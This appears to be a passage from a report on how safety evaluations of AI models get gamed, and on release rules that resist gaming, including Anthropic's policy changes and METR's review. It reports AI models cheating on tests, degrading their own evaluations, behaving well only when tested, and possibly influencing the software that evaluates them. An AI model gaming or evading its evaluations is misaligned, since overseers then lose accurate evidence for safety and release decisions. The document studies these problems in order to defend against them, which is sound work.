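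The distinction matters because adding more tests can help against an agent that games a fixed test, but may fail against one that degrades tests. A capable agent could weaken the tests faster than the designer improves them.

Wang and Huang proved their results only for the Goodhart regime. For the Campbell regime, they conjecture that above some level of capability an agent starts to spend effort on degrading its evaluation, and that just above this level a more capable agent may leave the designer worse off. They argue that, as capability rises, the agent must at some point gain more than it loses by degrading the test, but they have not shown in general that this stays true at higher levels. They also assume that an evaluation never covers more as the agent becomes more capable. That is plausible if people do the checking, but less so if the developer can use equally capable models as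 graders.

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's cheating similarly prevented a robust estimate of its ability. But nobody has shown that the model was trying to spoil the measurement, so the case does not confirm the conjecture.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

A score can also stop tracking safety when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing for a measure can stop it from tracking the goal. The table adds a safety-score example for each.

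| Form | What breaks the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also chooses favourable errors | The best-scoring of ten equally safe versions looks safer than the rest |
| Extremal | The link holds for ordinary scores but not for extreme ones | Raising the refusal rate from 60% to 95% stops many harmful answers, but pushing it to 100% makes the model refuse a parent whose child has swallowed bleach |
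| Causal | The developer changes the score by a route that does not affect safety | Careful developers' models tend to include warnings, so another developer adds warnings to every answer |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A regulator accepts a public benchmark as proof of safety, and a company trains on copies of its items |

The regressional form is the luck involved in choosing the best of several versions, and it is unavoidable with any imperfect measure.

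Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the extremal form with wind gauges that read too low at speeds above those they were designed for. Anyone relying on one would underestimate the damage from the worst storms, even if it was accurate on ordinary days.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal form with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length correlates with quality. Rewarding length will produce longer answers, but not more informative ones.

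Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law closest to the adversarial form. This form includes the "cobra effect", named after a story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A developer that paid red-teamers for each failure they found could run into the same problem, because a tester would earn more from 50 variants of one jailbreak than from a week looking for a new kind of failure.

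Only the adversarial form requires someone whose aims differ from those of the person using the score. An honest developer can run into the other three by accident, so a score that has stopped tracking safety is not in itself evidence of gaming. A developer can also cause any of these three on purpose, and the score may look the same either way.

### Scores that stay useful under pressure

Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target, is too strong as a general rule. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, studies a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, so that very large ones are extremely rare, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores can accompany worse results on the goal itself.

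El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the error was unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They represent pressure by keeping only the cases whose score is above a bar, m, and then raising the bar. Four outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | What happens among the cases above the bar as it rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Score and goal stay correlated, and the average of the goal approaches its maximum |
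| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the average of the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average of the goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average of the goal falls towards its minimum |

They prove that the effect is benign when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. For a high bar:

average goal above the bar ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

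where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is positive if the error tends to be high when the goal is high. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each point on the bar brings 0.8 points of the goal. With c = 1 it brings 0.71, and with c = −1 a full point. Raising the bar therefore keeps selecting better models, although among the very highest scorers the exact order means little.

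They also construct a case with a strong effect. The goal has an average of 1, very large errors are fairly common, and the largest occur mostly where the goal is low. In one version, where the errors have shape 3 and scale 1, the average goal above a high bar m is about 1/m². With the bar at 20, it is about 1/400 of its normal level. Almost everything that gets over the bar does so because of a huge error.

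Whether choosing models with high safety scores leads to safer models depends mainly on the kind of error the test allows. On a long benchmark, random sampling error is approximately normally distributed, so a developer who chooses high scorers can still expect to get safer models. But memorised answers can give an unsafe model a perfect score. If a few models in a comparison have memorised the test, a rule that accepts only perfect scores may select mainly those models.

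The mathematics is only a rough guide because the proofs use scores that rise without limit, unlike percentages. The proofs also leave out adversaries, so they cover selection but not deliberate gaming. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that researchers still need to measure how common very large errors are in real applications.

### Schools and cars

Some of the best evidence for Campbell's law comes from schools. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools, using every pupil's answer to every question on a standardized test from 1993 to 2000. One sign they looked for was a large jump in a class's scores followed by an unusually small gain or a fall the next year. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers in the middle of the test. The two signs are largely unrelated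 in honest classrooms, but a teacher who alters answer sheets produces both.

They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method missed many cases. When they simulated a teacher who corrected six answers for half of the class, it detected fewer than 60% of cases.

In spring 2002 the school system let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows average reading gains since the previous year.

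| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On a retest, the classes suspected of cheating lost more than half of their gains, while classes with large gains and normal answer patterns kept theirs. Retesting AI models with new questions could similarly distinguish inflated scores from real gains.

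The Chicago data also fit the four conditions. In 1996 the city began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached national norms in reading, and soon afterwards it required pupils in some grades to pass the test to move up. For a class one standard deviation below average, each policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by around half a percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. Classes equally far above average, which had little to fear from the policies, showed no significant change. Cheating was more common where teachers gave the test to their own pupils. It was much rarer in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher who cheated would have had to handle two different tests.

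Most classrooms showed no sign of serious cheating even under the new rules. *To Catch a Cheat*, in Education Next, describes the problem as serious enough to need attention but too limited to cast doubt on teachers in general.

Volkswagen's case shows what can happen when a company knows the test in advance and regulators test only in a laboratory. The company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure, according to the official notice of violation quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These inputs matched the official test procedure. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the vehicles turned their emissions controls fully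 on only during the test and otherwise emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem when they found that emissions in real driving differed from test results. It put the total cost to Volkswagen at about $21 billion. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* gives the criminal penalty as $2.8 billion. The risk of such large penalties had not deterred the company, presumably because it did not expect to be caught.

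An AI model that recognises a test is like Volkswagen's cars in that both behave well only when tested. But Volkswagen set out to deceive the regulators, whereas an AI model may learn to behave this way without anyone at the developer intending it.

### Hospital waiting times

English hospitals provide the best evidence that people can respond to a demanding target mainly by doing better work. In 2000 the government set a maximum wait for non-emergency treatment and tightened it in steps, from 18 months in 2001 to six months at the end of 2005. Under this regime, which critics called "targets and terror", the government published each hospital's results, and managers who did badly could lose their jobs.

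Scotland had no such regime, so *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) uses it as a comparison for England. For each outcome, the paper subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England after the policy began, which removes trends that affected both countries.

| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
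| Wait at the 90th percentile (longer than 90% of waits) | 55 days shorter |
| Non-emergency admissions | 11% higher |
| Emergency admissions | No significant change |
| Length of stay | No significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attack patients | 2.1 percentage points lower |

The targets may not have caused the fall in deaths, since other things also changed in England, but the figures show no sign that hospitals sacrificed quality for speed.

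Propper and colleagues did find some manipulation. Patients did not count towards the target if a hospital suspended them or removed them from its waiting list. When the share of patients about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, a hospital admitted nearly 1% more patients, but it also suspended about 1.9% more and removed about 2.7% more. Real improvement and gaming happened together, as in the example with rising costs.

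Researchers disagree about whether urgent patients suffered. *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a history of the policy, says that total hospital activity hardly increased and that hospitals met the targets by treating the longest waiters ahead of more urgent cases. Propper and colleagues found that non-emergency admissions clearly rose and that hospitals under more pressure from the targets did not treat fewer urgent cases promptly. But they could not settle the question by comparing England with Scotland, because the two countries had begun to diverge on urgent cases before the policy.

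The evidence on emergency departments is also mixed. England told its hospitals to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours. *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) studied all 155 hospital trusts and found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006. It also looked for signs that hospitals were putting less effort into things the target did not measure, or that the figures looked better than the reality, and found no evidence of either. However, *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes gaming of the English targets as well documented. VoxEU shows an obvious spike in waits just under four hours in data from 2011 to 2013. The spike proves that the limit affected behaviour, but hospitals could have produced it by treating people faster or by changing what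 they recorded.

A long hospital wait is itself one of the harms the government wanted to reduce, so a hospital that really shortened its waits had achieved part of the goal. Most safety scores, such as the refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts, are only proxies for harm in the world. The hospital evidence is therefore more encouraging for measures close to the outcome, such as the share of real conversations in which a model gives dangerous advice.

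### Crash tests and older AI benchmarks

Car crash ratings have improved safety, but they have also led carmakers to design narrowly for the tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, has reported that drivers of cars rated "good" in one of its frontal tests were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". In 2012 it added a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers improved their designs to protect drivers, but when the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings in 2016, only one would have earned a good rating. In many cases, manufacturers had neglected the untested side, much as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts.

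AI researchers have also checked whether years of competition made their benchmark scores less reliable. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to build a new version of an image recognition test. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new version but ranked in nearly the same order, and the researchers thought slightly harder images explained the drop better than overfitting. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, to match a popular test of primary-school maths. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, by up to about 8 percentage points, while the leading models of the time mostly kept their scores.

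These studies are now dated, and they concern general ability, which developers want for its own sake. But they show that a heavily used public benchmark can still rank models well, and that the gap between scores on old and new items can range from negligible to large, depending on the developer.

### Where the argument fails or needs changing

Some safety benchmark scores don't affect release decisions. A company that would release its model whatever the result has little reason to game the test, except perhaps to help its reputation. A reader can check whether the score has ever delayed or prevented a release. If it never has, Campbell's law is a poor explanation for a surprising result, but the score also provides no protection against the release of an unsafe model.

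Saturation can look like gaming because a high score stops being informative in both cases. New items of the same difficulty can distinguish the two, since a model that only memorised the old items will do worse on the new ones. Harder items instead help separate models that have all mastered the old ones.

Honest errors should be about as likely to make a developer's models look less safe as more safe. If a company has corrected eight independent errors and all eight had made its models look safer, the chance that honest errors would all fall that way is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. Even then, the staff may not have been dishonest. People tend to recheck results that disappoint them and accept results that please them, so flattering errors survive longer. This is a form of the pressure Campbell described, and it can happen without anyone involved noticing.

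The argument is different for tests of dangerous capabilities, because the developer benefits from a low score and can get one by testing less thoroughly. Less thorough testing also saves money, so gaming has a negative cost in the terms of the earlier example. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't help, since a half-hearted test with secret questions also produces a low score. Someone else has to detect the gaming by trying harder, such as an outside team that gets a much higher score from the same model.

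Replacing scores with expert judgement would not remove the pressure. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite testers' unease, so at the time nobody had much reason to influence the testers. If their unease could block a launch, managers would have a motive to pick less anxious testers, shorten their access or argue about the wording of their reports. A developer can influence an expert panel at least as easily as a benchmark, and outsiders may find that influence harder to detect because they cannot rerun a manager's conversation with an expert. The Chicago votes that Campbell distrusted were also human judgements, and they came under pressure because so much depended on them.

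## Setting release rules that are harder to game

A developer that wants its safety evidence to be hard to game must decide before testing begins what will permit a release. It has four main options. It can set a numeric threshold, such as failing fewer than 2% of the items in a named test. It can add a safety margin, so that a model passes only if its result is far enough below 2% to allow for error. It can have its staff weigh all the evidence and publish a written judgement. Or it can make the release depend on an outside assessor's finding.

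| Rule | What speaks for it | How a developer can game it | How the gaming shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric threshold | Anyone can check it, and a manager in a hurry cannot argue with it | Train on the items, pick the luckiest version, or change the test or the limit | The model does worse on new items, or the test or limit changes after a poor result |
| Threshold with a safety margin | A lucky run or a slightly lenient grader is less likely to decide the release | Allow only for errors that are easy to calculate, or shrink the margin when a model comes close | Outsiders' results differ from the developer's by more than the margin |
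| Written judgement | One severe failure can outweigh a good average, and staff can discount a saturated test | Decide first, then give most weight to the evidence that agrees | The conclusion stays the same from model to model while the reasons for it change |
| Outside assessor's finding | The assessor has less to gain from an early launch | Pick a friendly assessor, allow little time, supply an early version or block publication | The contract, the dates and the list of what the assessor could see |

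A safety margin is easy to calculate if chance is the only source of error. If the limit is a 2% failure rate and the developer wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below it, the model can fail at most 12 items (1.2%) on a 1,000-item test, or nearly 1.8% of the items on a 10,000-item test. A longer test needs a smaller margin, but length does not help if the model trained on the items. A better margin would also allow for the gap between earlier models' results on the developer's own test and their results on outsiders' tests.

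For dangerous capabilities, even the size of the margin is hard to establish. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, so that tests would give warning well before further training made a model dangerous. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques.

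### Why judgement has gained ground

Numeric thresholds work only while the tests can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It had planned to rule this out if the model scored below set limits on benchmark tasks. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those limits, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. The model had also saturated all of Anthropic's current hacking tests.

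Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. The company found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own, but warned that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way.

In April, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could not dramatically accelerate AI research, but it held this view with "less confidence than for any prior model". The model had saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests. Anthropic also said it had found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate what its models can do.

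In September, Anthropic skipped its automated AI research tasks for Claude Mythos 5.1 because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It did test how well the model could run a deceptive influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

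A developer can respond to a saturated capability test in two ways. It can assume the model has the dangerous ability and apply the safeguards, as Anthropic does for help with known biological weapons. Or it can look for other evidence that the model lacks it, as Anthropic did for AI research. Either may be reasonable, but a developer that chooses after seeing the score can pick whichever is less burdensome. A release rule should therefore specify in advance what an inconclusive result triggers.

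### How Anthropic changed its own rule

Anthropic's policy moved in the same direction as its evidence. Version 2 required the company to have a defined set of safeguards once a model crossed a capability threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes that version as a "binary trigger". Version 3 took effect on February 24, 2026. The table follows the comparison in Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI.

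| | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest safeguards | Anthropic's own commitments, with an escape clause if a rival went ahead without them | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | An implied promise to pause | No implied promise |
| Thresholds for AI research | Replacing an entry-level researcher, then dramatically accelerating progress | Only the second, defined as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
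| Future safety work | Broad standards for more capable models | A public roadmap of specific goals that are not binding |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Existing protections against biological and chemical misuse stayed in place. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if it has a very highly capable model and has significantly redacted the report. A later revision, version 3.2, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request a review itself. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

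When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3, it said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Longer studies have not resolved it, partly because more powerful models are available by the time a study ends. The company also said that governments had acted slowly and that it might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone.

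Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on version 3, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he argues that staff who find a requirement unreasonable tend to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose. This is a rare inside account of the pressure Campbell described, which here affected expert judgement as well as test scores.

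Critics accept some of this reasoning but object that outsiders now have less to check. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent", though he credits Anthropic with saying so openly before it broke its old rule. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who thinks the old policy was unworkable but that people should still hold the company to account for abandoning it. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the new risk reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single step sets off an alarm. Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably but warn that Anthropic will largely be "grading its own homework".

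The old rule was harder to check than it looked, because its most important input, whether a model had crossed a threshold, already depended on Anthropic's judgement. The greater loss under version 3 is in what follows from that judgement. Under version 2, if Anthropic had announced that a model had crossed a threshold and then released it without the required safeguards, everyone could have seen the breach. Under version 3, Anthropic can publish a report that calls the risk high and explain why it is going ahead.

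A threshold that changes as a model approaches it is a possible sign of gaming, so the timing of two changes by Anthropic matters. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could replace an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, version 3 removed that threshold. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading of its threshold for novel biological weapons, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to the people it was worried about. It said it would probably revise the wording, and did so in May. Mythos 5.1 fell short of the revised threshold, which requires a model to substitute for scarce experts.

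There is a good case that neither change was gaming. Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy for about a year, and a threshold that many ordinary models cross cannot distinguish the dangerous ones. Anthropic also announced the biological change in advance and published a marked-up copy. Readers can therefore compare the two versions and ask whether Mythos Preview would have passed under each, which they could not do if the company had reinterpreted the old text without saying so.

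### METR's review of a written judgement

Outside review can reveal weak evidence behind a developer's risk judgement. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that conclusion but finds the report's evidence inadequate to support it.

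Most of the objections concern the survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%, although a 40% chance would be alarming.

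Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But the company followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so it would have missed any employee who misread the question and gave too low an answer.

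Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and the table with the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this might nudge people towards reassuring answers. It also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

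METR's broadest objection was that Anthropic's argument ruled out only full automation, when AI could greatly accelerate research before then, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field during months of public use. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

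One of the five survey participants never directly answered whether Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but Anthropic reported that none of them believed it did. METR called this summary a significant issue. It published a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the summary in a revised report, but its main criticisms of the survey remained. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited other evidence, including daily use by its researchers, an index of general capability, internal measures of the pace of its research, and METR's own tests. This is closer to what METR had recommended, but Anthropic redacted many of the internal measures from its public report.

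One weakness of the review process was that Anthropic could veto publication, although it did not do so or redact anything. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

### Protections against gaming

A developer can make any of the four rules harder to game by adding protections, starting with the test items. An outside body should write them, keep them hidden and replace them regularly. It should also limit how often a developer can submit a model, because each score reveals a little about the test. One of the biology tests that Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1 worked this way. Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of a virus shell, and the model had to predict which would assemble correctly, submitting its predictions only once per attempt. Outsiders cannot check hidden items for mistakes, so the owner should publish old items when it retires them.

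Outsiders should then run the tests on the final version. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's experts mostly worked with an earlier version that had no safeguards. The company suspected that this version had more pronounced weaknesses than the released one, which modestly reduced its confidence in the results. Yet a summary in the model's system card describes all the evaluations as run on the final snapshot, so readers have to consult the card's detailed sections to learn that some were not. If there is no time to repeat a long study, assessors can at least repeat its most worrying cases. They can also record a digital fingerprint of the model's files and check that it matches the released version.

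The developer should fix the grading rules before it sees any answers. In another Dyno test, in which models design RNA sequences, Anthropic had thresholds based on human performance. It later found two measures that better distinguished recent models. It reported both for Mythos 5.1 but kept applying the thresholds to the original measures. If it had moved the thresholds to the new measures after seeing the scores, nobody could have told whether it had picked those measures because they gave the answer it wanted.

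When a grader or a test does have to change, the developer should run the old and new versions together. Anthropic updated its test of virology questions with images and published both sets of scores for two older models:

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not reported | 0.58 |

The two older models rank in opposite order on the old and new versions. Mythos 5.1 looks slightly less knowledgeable about viruses than Opus 5 if its new score is compared with Opus 5's old one, but slightly more knowledgeable if both new scores are used. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and every score is far above the human experts' 0.221. But if the threshold had been 0.57, the choice of version would have decided which of the two older models crossed it.

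Results should also reflect severity. Suppose model A fails 20 of 1,000 items, each time by writing a cruel joke. Model B fails only eight, seven with cruel jokes and one with working instructions for a nerve agent. If a joke counts as 1 and the instructions count as 1,000, A scores 20 and B scores 1,007, with lower scores being better. If the instructions count as only 10, B scores 17 and looks safer than A. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the result. A separate limit for each level of severity is harder to manipulate, and the limit for the worst level can be zero reproducible failures.

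Finally, the developer should answer every serious red-team objection in writing. OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to give testers' impressions more weight, but that promise is hard to check without a record. The answer should include the objection, the evidence for and against it, what the developer changed, who retested the model and whether the original tester is satisfied. Testers can be wrong, so they need not have a veto, but a developer that overrules one should have to give its reasons before the launch, when it does not yet know how the decision will turn out. METR's review is a good model for writing objections because it takes Anthropic's claims one at a time and rates the reasoning and the information separately from whether METR agrees.

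None of these protections should punish people for finding problems. If a developer penalises only the failures that someone detects, hiding a failure avoids the penalty just as well as fixing it, and may be easier.

### What governments require, and assessors inside companies

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines elements of all four rules. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code defines in advance which risks it will accept, adds a safety margin for errors such as half-hearted testing, and releases a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable. It then sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining the decision, with random samples of the model's answers in tests. The samples make it harder to hide a lenient grader.

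The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless a company's model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or the company searches and finds nobody qualified. Both exceptions are reasonable, but a developer could abuse them by stretching the meaning of "similar" or by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office can check for this, since the company has to justify its choice. The public sees much less, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary.

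A June 2026 US executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the arrangement works like a licence in practice. The Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that officials would not disclose how the testing works.

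Government testers can use classified knowledge and keep their test items secret, so their tests would be hard to train on. Thirty days is also ten times as long as Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. But if the government publishes neither its criteria nor its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed for safety or political reasons. A developer seeking approval may then find lobbying cheaper than safety work.

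Another proposal is for outside assessors to work inside a company for months, with access to its staff, test records and unreleased models. The main argument is that most evidence of gaming is inside the company. By reading dated records and asking staff, embedded assessors could learn how many versions the developer tried, when it set a threshold, which tests it dropped and who objected, none of which they could see from the finished model alone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise that took a step in this direction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

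Embedded assessors might become too friendly with the people they assess, and a company could stop inviting them after a harsh report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approach offers a partial answer. It stations its own inspectors at operating power plants and moves them to other sites after some years. The plant's owner neither chooses them nor decides what they report. AI assessors would need similar independence, including the right to publish their conclusions after removing only sensitive details. But few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for AI companies or hope to.

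### One release under four rules

Suppose a developer's policy allows release if the model fails fewer than 2% of the items in a public test of 1,000 harmful requests. The new model fails 0.8%. An outside body runs a hidden test of 1,000 items on the same kinds of request, and the model fails 3.5%. A red-teamer also finds a way to make the model give usable instructions for releasing a toxic gas, and two colleagues reproduce the failure.

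| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric threshold | Release | 0.8% is below 2% |
| Threshold with a safety margin | Release | Eight failures in 1,000 put the true rate below about 1.4%, with 95% confidence |
| Written judgement | Depends on who writes it | The rule does not say how much each result counts |
| Outside assessor's finding | Do not release yet | The assessor has seen the hidden result and the severe failure |

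Both thresholds fail here because they apply only to the public test. The margin allows for bad luck, but the gap between the public failure rate of 0.8% and the hidden rate of 3.5% is about four standard errors, so luck is a poor explanation. A margin based on earlier models' results could have worked. If those models had also failed about four times as often on hidden items, the developer could have required a public failure rate below 0.5%, which this model would not have met.

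The written judgement could depend on how much pressure the team is under. A cautious team would write that the hidden test is probably the better guide and that the gas instructions are unacceptable. A team under pressure could write that the hidden items were unusually difficult, that the red-teamer was exceptionally skilled and that the model is safer than its predecessor on the standard test. Each of those statements might be true, so the developer should have to test them.

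Running the previous model on both tests would show whether the hidden items are harder. If it fails 3% of the public items and 3.2% of the hidden ones, the tests are about equally difficult, and the new model has improved only on the one its developer could see. That suggests the new model was trained on the public items or something close to them, though not necessarily on purpose. If the previous model instead fails 3% of the public items and 12% of the hidden ones, the hidden test is harder, and the new model has improved by a similar proportion on both. The 2% limit would then need adjusting before it was applied to the hidden test.

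The severe failure does not depend on any of this, so the outside assessor is right to advise against release in either case. But the advice protects the public only if the developer has to follow it or respond to it publicly. If the contract lets the developer veto the assessor's report, outsiders may see only the 0.8% figure.

A rule with the protections described above would use the public test only for early screening. It would apply the limit and the margin to hidden items, and any reproducible failure of the worst kind would stop the release. This developer would have to delay the launch, or restrict the model to vetted users if those users could not misuse the same flaw. After a repair, the red-teamer would try new variants of the attack. If 300 varied attempts all failed, the success rate for attempts of that kind would probably be below 1%. The outside body would also test the repaired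 model on 1,000 new hidden items, and it could fail no more than 12.
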